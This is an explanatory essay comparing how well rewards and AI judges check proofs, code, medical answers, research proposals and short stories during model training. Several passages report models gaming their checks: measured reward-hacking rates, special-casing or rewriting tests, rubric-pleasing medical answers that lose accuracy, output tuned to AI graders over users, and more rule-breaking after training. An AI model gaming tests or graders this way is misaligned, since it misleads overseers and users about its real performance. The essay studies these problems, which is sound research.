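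Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, an AI security company, found reward-hacking rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 across 25 scenarios, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the high end of the range, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

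Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an audit of 27.6% of the problems in that coding benchmark, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. Some tests required one particular way of writing the code, and others checked for features that the task hadn't mentioned. OpenAI also found that problems from the benchmark had leaked into models' training data.

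Even a real improvement in correct answers doesn't show that the reward caused it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen mathematics model on random rewards, and its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Spurious rewards often failed to help models from other families, so training had probably brought out habits that the Qwen model already had. Writing experiments could have the same problem. Singhal and colleagues' length-only reward was one useful control, and a run with random scores would be another.

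A verifiable reward can still be hacked, but the hacking is easier to prove. Anyone who gives the word counter a fourth sentence will see that it doesn't work, and the developer can add that sentence to the tests. No such test exists for the line about the keeper's lost brother. One reader may find it pointless and another may like it, and they can't settle the disagreement by running the story on a new input.

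Some hacking may also fall outside what such tests measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, judges GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. His *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports that most user feedback was negative. The same model had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test. The two findings are compatible, since a model can stop breaking rules and still produce what a grader will rate highly, but Mowshowitz's account is an impression and doesn't establish a cause.

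### Answers made of facts

Medical and scientific answers are harder to check than code but easier to check than fiction. A judge usually has to read them, but many of the criteria concern facts. If a rubric requires an answer to warn against combining two drugs, a doctor can look up whether the warning is right, which isn't possible for a criterion such as whether a character's grief feels earned.

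Facts also make it easier to find mistakes in the rubric itself. In another experiment, Mehta and Chen trained the Nvidia model to answer questions about PDF documents, using criteria that stated the expected values. AI models then audited the test and found 49 broken criteria, which the researchers removed, and another 27 that needed clearer grading instructions.

| Share of answers meeting every criterion | Before training | After training | Gain |
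|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubrics | 10.4% | 24.2% | 13.8 points |
| Corrected rubrics | 12.4% | 31.0% | 18.6 points |

One broken criterion can make an otherwise perfect answer fail this measure, so the errors had hidden about a quarter of the improvement. An audit of a story rubric could find criteria that contradict or repeat each other, but no document would show whether the ending should be ambiguous.

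Evaluation can go wrong even when answers can be checked against facts. In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores because the original evaluation was misconfigured. Mahmoud and colleagues trained medical models that met more criteria while becoming less accurate. But a doctor can identify a false claim, and the developer can add a penalty for it.

Stories also have some features that can be checked, such as whether a character's name changes halfway through or whether the draft answers the prompt. AI judges aren't always good at this. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, judges asked to pick the better of two stories were right only 50% to 70% of the time when one story answered a different prompt. Those judges were small, older models, and newer ones may well do better, but such checks cover little of what readers care about.

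### Judging research

Research proposals have more in common with stories, because experts often have to decide which ones are promising before anyone can know whether they are right. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models share the preferences of AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and four researchers from a group of ten scored each one from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

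Before the discussions, one researcher's preferences matched another's 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Agreement rose to 68% for revised judgements that the researchers were strongly confident in. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements with scores at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs. Nearly all the others scored within the range that guessing could produce, and the margin of error for each model was about 10 points either way.

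The result is worse for pairs of proposals that answer the same prompt, which is the kind of comparison GRPO makes. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different prompts, so its overall score implies that it was right on only about 4 of the 18 same-prompt pairs. Models tended to favor whichever proposal answered the prompt more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the prompt raised accuracy on the same-prompt pairs by 17 points, or about three pairs.

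Sarah Wang reran TASTE with newer models in November 2026 and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* Two other models scored near chance. Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, reports that with a shortcut removed, scores have been falling over time, especially for OpenAI's models. He suggests that models and researchers may have different research philosophies. A score clearly below chance would fit this explanation, because a model with no relevant opinion should be right about half the time. With so few pairs, though, a score slightly below 50% could be bad luck.

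A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* worked out that each researcher spent about ten minutes judging each proposal, including discussion, and argued that neither the people nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion.

Models do much better when the research has a measurable result. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight fixed problems and a separate coding agent ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that AI agents could substantially reduce ten kinds of misbehavior that public benchmarks already measure. These results suggest that models' performance depends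 more on whether the work can be firmly checked than on its subject, though they don't contradict TASTE, since designing experiments and predicting colleagues' preferences are different skills.

Ye and Benton compare research and fiction most directly. They trained Qwen3-8B on stories, and they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write 1,000-word plans for alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert.

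| | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from training on the expert's scores | 39 points | 18 points |
| Share recovered with an unimproved weak judge | 8% | 39% |
| Approximate points recovered | 3 | 7 |
| Share recovered with rubrics based on the expert's comments | Up to 35% | About 35% |

Research plans may have seemed easier to judge than stories because of the models used. Haiku, used for research plans, is a stronger model than Qwen3-8B, used for stories. Haiku also comes from the same company as the expert it had to imitate, so it may have shared more of the expert's standards from the start. This could also explain why rubrics helped on stories but not on research plans. Ye and Benton would have needed to use the same models for both tasks to isolate the effect of the task.

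In research, as in fiction, a judge can be consistent and still disagree with people. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) had a judge rank attempts to reproduce published results, using a rubric for each task. Agreement was 0.66 between two rankings by the judge, 0.30 between two human experts, and 0.19 between the judge and a human. The researchers had picked tasks on which this judge and a simpler one disagreed most, so ordinary tasks might give higher figures.

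Judges can also mistake fluent AI text for good reasoning. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, an untrained judge gave scores of at least 0.9 out of 1 to some critiques that experts considered junk, including 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones. After training on expert ratings, it gave none of them such a high score. Training closed about half of the gap in overall judgement between this model and a version of Claude Opus.

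### The five tasks side by side

| Task | What checks the output | How often the check errs | What hacking looks like | Can a person spot it? | Cost of a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | A proof checker | Almost never, if the statement is right | Proving an easier statement | Yes, by reading the statement | Computing time |
| Code | Tests | Faulty tests in at least 59% of the often-failed problems OpenAI audited | Special-casing, rewriting tests | Yes, by trying new inputs | Computing time |
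| Medical answers | An AI judge with a mostly factual rubric | 8% to 17% of verdicts, compared with a panel of stronger models | Long answers that mention everything | Usually, with medical knowledge | A call to the judge, or a doctor's time |
| Research proposals | Researchers or an AI judge | 40% of pairs for the best model on TASTE | Plans that sound promising but aren't | Sometimes, though experts often disagree | About 10 minutes per researcher |
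| Short stories | Readers or an AI judge | 36% to 49% of pairs in a 2026 test on WritingPreferenceBench | Padding, ornate prose, repeated endings | Easily across many stories, less so in one | About half an hour and $20 for an expert |

The error rates come from different kinds of tests, so they give only a rough ordering.

### Noise or taste

One view is that scoring writing is the same problem as scoring work in other fields, only noisier. Policies over-optimise against AI judges on general instructions and medical questions as well as on stories. Experts disagree about research too, and in TASTE their initial agreement was closer to chance than that of many fiction readers. Some of their disagreements ended when one expert noticed a misreading.

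If the problem is noise, more judgements should help. If each reader has a 60% chance of picking the better story, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of 25 readers would pick it about 85% of the time. Writing would be more expensive to train on than mathematics, but developers could use the same methods and pay for more labels.

The other view is that writing differs in kind, because the target is readers' taste. In the voting example, there was a better story for the readers to find. But if readers are split between ornate and plain prose, a larger sample only measures that split more accurately, because the minority isn't mistaken.

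Taste also changes with exposure, whereas a proof stays valid however many people have seen it. A reader may enjoy the first story that ends at dawn but be irritated by the fortieth. If a popular model ended most of its stories this way, it could turn a good ending into a cliché. A judge trained on last year's preferences would then reward endings that readers no longer want, even if it had predicted those preferences perfectly.

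Novelty and taste affect the value of other kinds of work besides fiction. A research proposal loses much of its value once someone has carried it out, and programmers argue about style. But a program with unfashionable style still works and an experiment still produces a result, whereas a story has very little to evaluate apart from readers' responses.

The noise view seems right about many failures in current training runs. Readers with very different tastes would all object to contradictory dialogue or to a story that drifts into another language, and better judges should catch these failures. The taste view matters more once a policy has stopped making such mistakes. It also implies that developers need new judgements over time as well as a larger number of them.

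The size of the exposure effect is uncertain. A developer could measure it by giving one group of readers a story from the same policy every day for a month, then comparing their ratings of a new story with those of people who had never read the policy's work.

### Transfer between tasks

If training on mathematics or code also improved prose, developers could avoid much of the trouble with judges. Mehta and Chen give useful evidence on transfer in general, because they trained a fresh copy of the model on each of five datasets. Most published recipes mix datasets, so it is hard to tell what each one contributes.

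Some skills transferred well. Training on single requests with many constraints raised the score on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations, from 58.3% to 66.6%. Training on PDF questions raised the pass rate on AutomationBench, a test of office tasks that require software tools, by 8.0 points, although the model had never used those tools in training. After training, the model read the spreadsheets in these tasks more often.

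The same training also raised the share of AutomationBench tasks in which the model broke at least one rule, from 34.7% to 40.0%. Training on tool use, where breaking a rule could cancel the whole reward, lowered the share from 37.3% to 32.5%. This suggests that a model can carry over the ability to find information without learning restraint. A writing policy might likewise learn from other tasks to follow a complicated prompt, but not to leave out an unnecessary scene.

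Transfer can vary even within one field. The model that improved by 5.2 points on SWE-bench Pro V2 did not improve on SWE-bench Verified, where its score went from 73.3% to 72.8%.

None of these experiments measured literary prose, and there is little evidence on prose. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' runs without a planted bias, training on health questions lowered the WritingBench score somewhat, while training on instruction following barely changed it. Because a judge assigned the health rewards, the drop suggests that specialized training may weaken writing but is not evidence about verifiable rewards.

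*Is the Judge Its Twin?* examined how OLMo-2, an open model, judged stories after different stages of post-training. When the model was asked which story was more creative, the earlier stages strengthened its preference for longer stories, but the last stage, which uses verifiable rewards, barely changed that preference (the slope rose from 0.102 to 0.108). When asked which story was better, the finished model favored shorter ones. Training on checkable tasks may therefore have little effect on a judge's preferences, at least in this one small model.

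Laboratories routinely mix the two kinds of task, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2, but its report doesn't isolate the effect on fiction.

Mixing the two kinds of reward also raises a practical problem because their spreads differ. Suppose four of eight programs pass their tests, earning rewards of 1, and the others earn 0. If the developer only subtracts the mean, as Mehta and Chen did, the programs' advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. If four stories score 0.80 and four score 0.70, their advantages are 0.05 and −0.05, so each program influences the update about ten times as strongly as each story. Also dividing by the standard deviation gives every program and story an advantage of 1 or −1. The stories then count as much as the programs, even if the judge would have ranked the stories differently on a second reading.
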